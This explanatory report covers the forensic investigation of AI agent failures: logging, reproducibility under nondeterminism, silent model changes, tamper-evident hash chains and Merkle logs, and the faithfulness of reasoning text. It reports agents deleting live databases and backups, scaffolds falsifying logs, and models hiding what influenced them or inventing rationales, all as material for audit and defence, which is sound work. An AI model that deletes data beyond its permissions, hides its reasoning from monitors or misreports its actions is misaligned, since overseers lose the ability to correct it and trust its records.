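An agent on a user's laptop may leave its only full record there, where the user can edit it or lose it with the machine. Its behaviour can also depend on files that the company has never seen. Pi, the open-source scaffold that Hagar used, looks for instruction files, installed skills and extensions on the computer where it runs. Hagar switched this search off for the experiments and had the framework record whatever each session loaded. A company cannot always switch the search off, but it can log the name and hash of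 every file that a session loads.

Sending telemetry to a central server preserves it if a laptop is lost, but the telemetry may be incomplete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can report the conversation, the requested model and the tool calls under OpenTelemetry's names. However, it does not set agent names or use the standard span names, so a company has to add these before its logs match those of its other agents. The monitoring company Honeycomb explains how to do this.

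Kainan and Hershman describe three ways to collect a session: through hooks (points at which the scaffold reports an event), from the transcript that the scaffold keeps, or through a proxy that relays the agent's traffic. The proxy works even if the scaffold reports nothing, but it records only the traffic that passes through it, so an employee who connects an agent by another route leaves no record. Kainan and Hershman therefore treat a missing session as a failure to be explained, never as a sign that nothing happened. Similarly, when an agent runs a script, the log may show that the script started but not which files it changed. Identifying those files requires a record from the operating system or a comparison of the files before and after the script ran.

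### Runs that cross several companies

Suppose the retailer's agent, after deleting the customers' records, asks a mailing company's agent to remove the same people from its lists. Each company now has only part of the record of what happened. The two parts are easy to join if the retailer's software passes the trace identifier along with the request and the mailing company's software stores it. Otherwise, somebody has to match the records by time and content, and the mailing company may have handled thousands of similar requests that night.

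Matching records by time is unreliable because computers' clocks differ, a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues raise. If the retailer logs a request at 02:20:04 and the mailing company, whose clock is slow, logs its arrival at 02:20:01, the request appears to arrive before it was sent. If both logs include an identifier carried by the message, an investigator can match the two entries and tell that the sending came first. Both companies should still record how far their clocks were from a common reference, since an investigator may need to compare events that no message connects.

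The mailing company's log should also show on whose behalf its agent acted. Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to record the whole chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that started it. Here, the log would show that the request came from the retailer's second agent, which acted for the first agent, which acted for employee 114. The mailing company may be unable to check the earlier links, and the retailer may not want to reveal them.

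Commercial secrecy can also keep records from an investigator. For customer service cases, Kainan and Hershman let a company leave session logs out of its signed statement if the logs contain another firm's product secrets. The statement still shows that an agent handled the case and which policy it received, but an investigator who needs the transcript has to get it from whoever kept it. The retailer has the best chance of securing that access if, before the two agents exchange any messages, the contract specifies which identifiers the mailing company must store, how long it must keep its half of the log and who may ask for it.

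## Whether a failure can be reproduced from its records

A complete log shows the retailer what its agent did, but it can only suggest why. In the sample log, the scaffold cut the table description short just before the agent decided that customers with no last order were inactive. To find out whether the cut mattered, an engineer could replay the run from that point, once with the shortened description and once with the full one. The comparison is useful only if the agent behaves much the same way under the same conditions. It may not, because a language model can respond differently to identical input, and the developer may have changed the model since the incident without changing its name.

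### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the agent is about to write either "inactive" (score 2) or "unknown" (score 1), and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1 it writes "inactive" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent. At zero the software skips the draw and always takes the highest score.

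An operator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, or by recording the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random draws. The outputs may still differ because the scores vary slightly between runs.

That variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives

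1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and then 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000 again.

Adding the small numbers first gives

4 + 4 = 8, and then 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A large model does the same thing in binary, over billions of additions for each token.

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because the number of requests the server processes together, known as the batch size, can change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed this in September 2025. Engineers had attributed the variation to the parallel design of AI chips, in which many cores work at once and may finish in an unpredictable order. The paper showed that this explanation is mostly wrong, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same answer each time.

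*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers, *a* to *d*. If a request is alone in its batch, the software keeps two cores busy by having one compute *a* + *b* and the other *c* + *d*, then combines the results. If the batch holds four requests, each core works on whole requests and adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the retailer can neither see nor control.

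The resulting differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, even a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The new token then becomes part of the input for the next step, and the two texts can diverge from there.

### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

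The laboratory then switched to batch-invariant versions of the parts of the software that add numbers. These versions add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the system was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after that version was improved.

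On larger systems the penalty can be worse. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant software cut a server's throughput by up to 74 per cent. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can slow every other request in its batch, reducing total throughput by 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues get repeatable output with less slowdown by processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to the same size with dummy entries. In one comparison, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 32.6 with padding and 88.4 with batch-invariant software. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips all stay the same.

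Serving software may not reproduce a run exactly, even in a mode designed to be deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. One of their tests closely resembles a forensic replay. The model writes its text one token at a time when an agent first runs, but if an investigator restarts the agent halfway through, the server reads all the earlier text at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. With the small model Gemma 3, the four deterministic configurations gave identical scores in between 3 and 192 of 384 such comparisons. Qin and colleagues' own system matched all 384, and they proved mathematically that it should, though it is slower than the ordinary modes. By their strict standard, a difference in the last digit of one score counts as a mismatch even if the text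 stays the same.

Few companies will accept such a slowdown in everyday use just in case an incident needs investigating later. So for most incidents, an investigator cannot expect to regenerate the original text word for word, even with good records and the right model.

### One name, several models

An investigator can cope with a model whose output varies a little between runs, but a model that has changed since the incident is a bigger problem, because the results of a rerun may describe a different system from the one that failed.

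*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on a range of tasks and drew attention to changes in their behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that those versions were openly different, so the earlier study did not show that anyone had swapped a model in secret. Later cases are harder for a customer to spot.

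The name GPT-4o covered different models and instructions within a few days in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a flattering update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who put the same question to GPT-4o on the Wednesday before the release, on the Saturday and early on the Monday would have reached the old model, the new model, and the new model with the changed system prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

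Editing the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without any change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Faults in the infrastructure around a model can have the same effect. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the text. The third was a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates the model's program for a particular chip. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality*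 (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 faults from 5 August to 4 September. If two customers had sent the same request to the same model in the same minute, one could have got a sound answer and the other a faulty one. Their logs would not have shown why, because customers cannot see which server handled a request.

In spring 2026 the trouble lay in the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

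- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and told users so in the product. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning text once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt demanding shorter replies. It removed the line on 20 April, after a test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

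The second change left the agent with less and less record of why it had acted. Anthropic's engineers had the code, the model and the users' reports, but they still took more than a week to confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had once gone idle, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. A log that recorded only the model's name would have been accurate throughout the episode but would not have helped.

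Some changes are deliberate replacements. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Google answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October 2026. An investigator who started work on 9 October and used the model name in the log would have tested the wrong model without seeing an error message. That replacement had a public date. *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes dated replacements from changes in how a company serves a model whose version stays the same. Companies acknowledge these serving changes in general terms but do not date them.

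Asking for a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gives only partial protection. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that the serving configuration behind such a name can change while the developer, in good faith, considers the model the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model described in a company's compliance documents may also differ from the one its customers are using.

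### How outsiders detect a change

Outsiders can sometimes use statistics to detect a model change that the developer has not announced. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave a measurably different distribution of answers. One possible reason is compression, in which a company stores the weights with fewer digits to save money.

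Chauvin and colleagues made the test sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, and cheap enough to run every hour. They send the letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest candidates. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers from an earlier period and a set of the same size from a later one.
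2. For each token, average its log probability within each set.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all tokens.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, something has changed.

For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services from ten companies for more than four months, comparing each day with the next and flagging only jumps of at least twelve standard deviations above the usual level. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. None was among OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share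 details. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how many of the 37 changes were real, or what they were.

The method works only where a service reveals log probabilities, as 23 per cent did. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model can change which one it outputs. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 services. A public notice confirmed that in one case the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

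The test's main weakness for an investigator is that it compares two periods, so somebody has to collect answers before the incident. If the retailer starts the morning after the deletion, it can detect only later changes to the model. An investigator can use the published weights for comparison if the model is open-weight, as Gao and colleagues did, but only the developer has the earlier version of a closed model. Hourly checks by the method of Chauvin and colleagues would cost an average of 52 cents a year per service, so a company whose agent can delete live records has little excuse for not running them.

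Intermittent faults are easier to miss. If a fault affects 16 per cent of requests at random, the rate in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing bug, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.84³) that three test requests will all miss it. The tests also cannot distinguish the effects of a new model from those of new hardware, and a change made shortly before an incident may be unrelated to it.

### Exact replay and repeated sampling

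An exact replay is an attempt to regenerate the original text token for token. Success would be strong evidence that the records are complete and that the model is the same one. A mismatch proves very little, since a different batch size could cause it.

The scaffold in the retailer's system should replay exactly, because it is mostly ordinary code. An engineer can feed it the model's recorded outputs without running the model, and it should again cut the table description to 2,000 characters and let the deletion through under rule 4. The research framework that Hagar built allows this by letting a researcher replace the model with predetermined responses. If the fault lies in the scaffold, this replay may be all the retailer needs.

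To find out why the model read a blank as "inactive", the engineer has to use repeated sampling instead, giving the model the same context many times and counting how often it fails. Hagar treats each run as one draw from a distribution for the same reason. His framework can also randomize the order of the runs, which reduces the risk that a change to a model partway through will affect one version of an experiment more than another.

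The engineer has to choose where each run starts. Starting at event 6 in the sample log takes only one model call. The model receives the context it had just before it wrote "so they are inactive", and the engineer checks whether it requests the deletion again. Starting from the employee's request at 18:02 is a fuller test but needs more material. By the third or fourth step, the agent may send the database a query it did not send the first time, and the recorded tool responses will not contain the answer. The engineer then needs a copy of the database as it stood that evening, isolated from the live one.

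These starting points give different failure rates. Suppose one in thirty runs from the original request reaches event 6, where the second agent reads the January note and the shortened description together, and three in ten of those end in deletion. The failure rate is then 30 per cent for runs started at event 6 and 1 per cent for runs started at the original request. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives either should state where its runs began.

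### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, a 95 per cent chance requires

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The engineer needs 299 runs. For rare failures the answer is close to 3 divided by the failure rate.

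| How often the failure occurs | Runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A developer learns almost nothing from trying to reproduce a customer's complaint ten times and seeing nothing wrong. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of runs, ten runs will all be clean about 90 per cent of the time. Even 299 clean runs show only that a rate above 1 per cent is unlikely. If a company runs its agent a million times a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs happens about a hundred times a day, and few test programmes would find it.

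Seeing a failure once shows that the model can produce it from that context. To show that the shortened description contributed, the engineer has to compare rates. Suppose the model requests the deletion in 12 of 1,000 runs with the short description and in none of 1,000 with the full one. If the description made no difference, the chance that all 12 requests would occur in runs with the short description would be about 1 in 4,000. The retailer can then reasonably conclude that shortening the description makes the deletion more likely, and that restoring the full version is worthwhile.

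Investigators cannot conclude with the same confidence that the cut caused the deletion on that Thursday, because something else, such as a faulty server, may have contributed that night. The result also describes the model the engineer tested, which may not be the one that ran. A low reproduction rate does not make the log less believable. Investigators hear only about the runs that went wrong, so a real one-in-a-thousand error can reach them and still not recur in a hundred attempts.

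The failure rate may matter in deciding who is to blame. If the agent fails in three runs out of ten, the retailer could have found the problem in an afternoon of testing. Testing would probably have missed a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and in that case it is more useful to ask why the agent had permission to delete live records without approval.

### What has to survive

Repeated sampling makes fewer demands on the records than exact replay does.

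| What to keep | For exact replay | For repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The same file | The same file |
| Full context, system prompt and settings, including the amount of reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Random seed | Yes, unless the temperature was zero | No |
| Serving software and hardware | Identical | Similar, unless the fault may lie there |
| Size of the batch at each step | Yes, unless the software is batch-invariant | No |
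| Tool responses | The recorded ones are enough | The recorded ones for a single step; a copy of the database for a whole run |

The retailer can keep the context, the tool responses and a copy of its database. The agent's memory and any documents it searches keep changing, so they need to be copied promptly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to freeze dated copies of both, along with the settings in force. The weights and serving software belong to the developer. A compulsory recorder on the retailer's agent would therefore preserve a good account of the incident, but the retailer could test explanations of it only while the developer kept the model available.

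Developers withdraw models often, and not always with a guaranteed period of notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that Google states no minimum notice for its stable models and a two-week minimum for previews. Google gave just over three months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash, announcing the closure on 18 February 2026 and shutting the model down on 1 June. That would give an investigator who started at once enough time to try to reproduce a failure, but a lawsuit would probably take longer. Google's terms also let it discontinue any service of this kind at any time without liability.

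A developer can keep a model's weights after withdrawing it from sale. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists. The promise is voluntary, and keeping the weights does not in itself let outsiders run them. An investigator would also need the software that served the model. The bugs of August 2025 were in routing, server settings and a compiler, so someone who ran the preserved weights on a correctly working system would have found nothing wrong.

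Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs about $46 a month at the standard cloud rate. Keeping the model ready to answer costs much more, because it ties up AI chips. A sensible rule would require developers to keep the weights, the serving software and a dated record of configurations for some years, and to restart a model when an investigator shows good reason. Exact replay may still depend on a type of chip that the developer no longer runs, but repeated sampling would usually work on newer machines.

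### Proving which model answered

Keeping every version of a model is of little use if investigators can't tell which one was running when the failure occurred. They also need a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, stored data and serving conditions that produced it, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation.

The simplest form would be a signed statement that the developer attaches to each response and the retailer stores in its log. The statement could contain hashes of the weights and the system prompt, so the developer would not have to reveal either. Its value would depend on how much of the system it covered. In the Claude Code episode, a hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same through all three changes. Whoever runs the scaffold would have to attest to it separately.

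A signed statement also requires the customer to trust the developer's honesty and the accuracy of its internal records. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which a tester with a trusted copy of the model repeats the request with the same random seed and compares the results. Fixing the seed leaves very few plausible outputs, so this method detects a different model much more easily than comparing general patterns in the text does. It tolerates small differences caused by rounding. But the tester needs the weights, so for a closed model only the developer or a third party it trusts can run the check.

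A developer can use cryptography to prove, without disclosing the weights, that a particular model produced an output. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system, zkLLM, took several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The retailer's agent called its model a few hundred times that night. At five minutes a proof, proving 300 calls would take 25 hours, so a developer would probably have to reserve this method for the few calls that delete data or move money.

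## Whether the records can be trusted

Replay and repeated sampling both start from the retailer's own log, which the retailer has an incentive to change. In the sample log, event 7 shows that rule 4 let the agent delete live records without approval, which puts the blame on the retailer's settings. The retailer could try to shift that blame by changing the entry to "Approved by employee 114" before a regulator receives a copy.

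Someone may have edited the entry after the scaffold wrote it. The entry may be genuine, but a later one withdrawing the approval may be missing. Or the scaffold may have recorded an approval that never took place. How much the regulator should worry about each possibility depends on who controls the log store. Cryptography is very good at exposing later edits. It helps much less with missing entries, and it cannot expose an entry that was false when written unless somebody other than the retailer also kept a record.

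### Hash chains

Engineers build tamper-evident logs from hashes. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns any text into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. *aiAuthZ*, a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, combines the previous hash, the entry's number and its content (*aiAuthZ* (2026) gives the scheme). For the retailer's log, that means

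hash₇ = H(hash₆, 7, content of event 7)

hash₈ = H(hash₇, 8, content of event 8).

If the retailer edits event 7, hash₇ changes and no longer fits hash₈. An examiner who recomputes the chain from the beginning finds the break.

The retailer can get round this by recomputing hash₇ and every hash after it, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves no break. An examiner needs a copy of a later hash that the retailer could not change to expose such a rewrite. If the retailer's software sends its latest hash to an outside party every hour, on the hour, somebody could rewrite event 7 undetected until 03:00, but not afterwards. The outside party can be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time and never sees the log.

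In 1998 the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect old log entries from someone who later breaks into the machine. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, hashes that key to make the next one, and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at event 500 finds only the current key and cannot recover the earlier key needed to forge event 7. The method protects an honest owner against intruders, but a dishonest owner could keep the old keys and use them to forge entries.

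### Merkle trees and consistency proofs

To check one entry in a hash chain, an examiner needs data for every later entry up to the one whose hash an outsider holds. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The operator hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. For eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
            /              \
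         1-4                5-8
        /    \            /     \
      1-2    3-4        5-6     7-8
      / \    / \        / \     / \
     1   2  3   4      5   6   7   8
```

To prove that event 7 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: those of event 8, of the pair 5-6 and of the group 1-4. The examiner then takes these steps:

1. Hash event 7.
2. Combine the result with the hash of event 8 to get 7-8.
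3. Combine that with 5-6 to get 5-8.
4. Combine that with 1-4 and compare the result with the published root.

Doubling the size of a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The examiner does not have to see any entry other than the one being checked.

The operator publishes each root in a signed tree head, a short statement that also gives the time and the number of entries. Without the number, two different logs can share a root. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source recorder for AI agents, describes an early version of the recorder that repeated the last entry whenever it had an odd number to pair, so a log of *a*, *b*, *c* had the same root as a log of *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*. Newer logs include the number of entries in the root.

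A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier tree head. Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log had four entries. That root is the hash of entries 1-4. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies the hash of entries 5-8. The regulator combines the two hashes and should get the new root. If the operator had altered entry 3, the result would not match the new root. Other log sizes require a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

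Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed trees of this kind for logging in 2009. *Right to History* (2026) cites their result that a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published in 2013, applied the idea to the certificates that authenticate websites. Public logs record the certificates, so a site's owner can find one that somebody else obtained for the site.

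An operator can keep two trees that each pass every check, and show one to the regulator and the other to the injured customers. This is called a split view, and nobody notices it unless the two sides compare roots. Certificate Transparency left this comparison to later work. In 2016 Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed a group of independent witnesses who cosign each tree head. A witness signs only if the new head is consistent with the last one it signed, and examiners reject a head without enough signatures. The operator would have to corrupt many of the witnesses to maintain two versions. Witnesses compare hashes and do not read the entries, so they cannot verify that an approval took place.

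### Protecting an agent's log

A company can also prevent edits by using write-once storage, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell. Files in it cannot be changed or deleted before a set date. In Amazon's strictest mode, even the account's chief administrator cannot override this, although that also makes it harder to erase personal data. The agent's account should be able to add to the store but not manage it. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database also deleted the backups, and it could presumably have deleted a log stored beside them.

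Another approach is to get evidence from the services an agent uses. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which a service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt lists the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a log that witnesses cosign. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the service's signature.

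In Figuera's tests, each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and 467 bytes. A night of 300 calls would therefore add about 0.14 seconds and 140 kilobytes, plus the delay in reaching a public log, which Figuera did not measure. A receipt would prove little against the retailer if it came from the retailer's own database server, but much more if it came from an outside hosting firm. Because the receipt contains only hashes, somebody still has to keep the text of the command. Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted the protocol. A service has little reason to produce evidence about someone else's agent unless a customer or a law requires it.

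Trusted hardware protects the program that writes the log. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's administrator cannot read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An examiner can compare this hash with that of the published recorder to check which program produced the log. *Right to History* cites an older design in which a trusted component kept an append-only record and reduced performance by about 4 per cent. But the hardware would also sign the hash of a recorder with a bug that loses events. The examiner also has to trust the manufacturer, and a sealed recorder can still log only the events that the scaffold sends it.

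NovaFabric combines several of these methods in software, without trusted hardware. It packages the record of each run, signs it, obtains an outside timestamp and adds the package to a Merkle log with cosigned tree heads. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September 2026 evaluation found that packages averaged 76 kilobytes. The software rejected all three kinds of tampering tested: an altered field, a missing signature and a changed timestamp. Recording slowed runs by 3.2 per cent on average, but the uncertainty range was from a 10.5 per cent speed-up to a 16.9 per cent slowdown, so the true effect on speed is unclear. Checking a whole log takes between 1.2 and 2 seconds per million entries.

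According to the evaluation, an early version recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any real run, and showed no error. Later, a server returned success responses for 41,774 uploads but wrote nothing to its database. After the first fault was fixed, the records covered an average of 65 per cent of the kinds of event that each test scenario called for, partly because NovaFabric cannot yet capture some kinds. A package would still have a valid signature even if it contained no approval records.

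Anyone who holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will reveal it. The evidence package includes the key for checking its signature, so a successful check doesn't show whose key signed the package unless the examiner has obtained the expected key separately.

### Missing and false entries

Designers of tamper-evident logs generally admit that these logs cannot guarantee a complete record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures cannot solve this problem.

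Suppose the retailer claims that a person approved every deletion its agent made in March. In one history, the agent made two deletions, both with approval. In another, it also made a third without approval, which the retailer never logged. The retailer's log is identical in both cases, with the same hashes, signatures and tree heads, so no sound method can confirm the claim from that log alone.

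A claim that every deletion was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. One authenticated deletion disproves it if an independent and complete record of approvals has no approval for that deletion. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. This discrepancy doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account.

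Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and had the scaffold falsify the log during each run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a made-up sentence. The chain passed as valid all 28 times, because the entries were false before the software hashed them.

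Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the scaffold rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing replies rejected for this reason or one other, though nothing in those logs looked wrong.

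Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked language models and people to spot the changes. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. A panel of people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

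Adding a second recorder outside the scaffold worked. The recorder logged the traffic between the scaffold and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Software then compared this log with the scaffold's own record in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented material in 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, all of them calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

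The researchers also built a scaffold that reported a failed test to the model as passed and recorded the same false result in its log. The model's traffic then matched the log, so the falsification could be detected only from the record of the test program's exit code. This record revealed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The retailer would therefore need an independent record of what happened in the database as well as a copy of the model's traffic. The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unknown how well the comparison works on an agent that runs all night.

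| Measure | What it can expose | Whom an examiner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the company keeps | Careless edits | The company |
| Tree heads that witnesses cosign | Any change or removal after cosigning | Enough of the witnesses |
| Receipts from the services called | Calls that the agent's log omits or misdescribes | Each service |
| Trusted hardware | Changes to the recording program | The chip's maker and the program's author |
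| Second recorder outside the scaffold | Omissions and inventions within its view | Whoever runs the second recorder |

Certificate Transparency offers a possible model for encouraging complete logs. Major browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. The retailer could similarly configure its database to delete a live record only when the command includes a receipt from an outside log. An agent then couldn't delete a live record through that route without leaving a log entry. The database would depend on the log being available, which is acceptable for deleting customer records but not for every search.

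### Reasoning text as testimony

A hash chain can show that the model wrote "These customers have no last order, so they are inactive", but it can't show that the model deleted them for that reason. Investigators should treat reasoning text as they would a witness's account, which can be sincere, incomplete or wrong.

Researchers test such accounts by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent in 41,832 runs. These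 figures depend on the scoring method, and Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

Models seem to disclose an influence more often when using it takes some reasoning. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints gave an answer, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without saying so. With the complex hints, the rate of undisclosed following fell close to chance for most models. This is probably because a model has to write out a long calculation to do it.

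If so, the reasoning text is more likely to show an elaborate plan to get round a safeguard than a snap judgement that a blank means "inactive". But the experiment gave the models no reason to hide anything. Dhoot and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning could remove this openness.

Agents' reasoning may be least reliable where investigators most need it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave fifteen models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to disclose that the answer was tailored if the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and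 telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A prankster's note in a customer record would also reach the retailer's agent in a tool result.

Reasoning text can also give a false explanation of how a model reached its answer. Dhoot and colleagues examined one model, OLMo 3, at successive stages of training. At an early stage, it often worked out the right answer, noticed that a hint it had been given pointed to a different one, and said it was giving in to the hint. After a later stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

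The reasoning text is still worth keeping. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the final answer did not, so a company that saved only the answers would have lost the reference. If the retailer's agent mentions the prankster's note in its reasoning, that is good evidence that the model took it in. If it does not, the note may still have affected what the agent did, and the investigator should rerun the step with the note removed.

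### Who should hold the records

The developer is in some ways well placed to keep a second copy, because it receives every request the retailer's agent sends to the model and the retailer cannot edit the developer's copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved a developer's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and each matched their own record byte for byte. But under many standard terms the developer deletes its copies after thirty days, and under zero data retention it never keeps any. The developer also has no record of what happened inside the database. If the retailer blames the model, the developer becomes an interested party, so its records need an outside check too.

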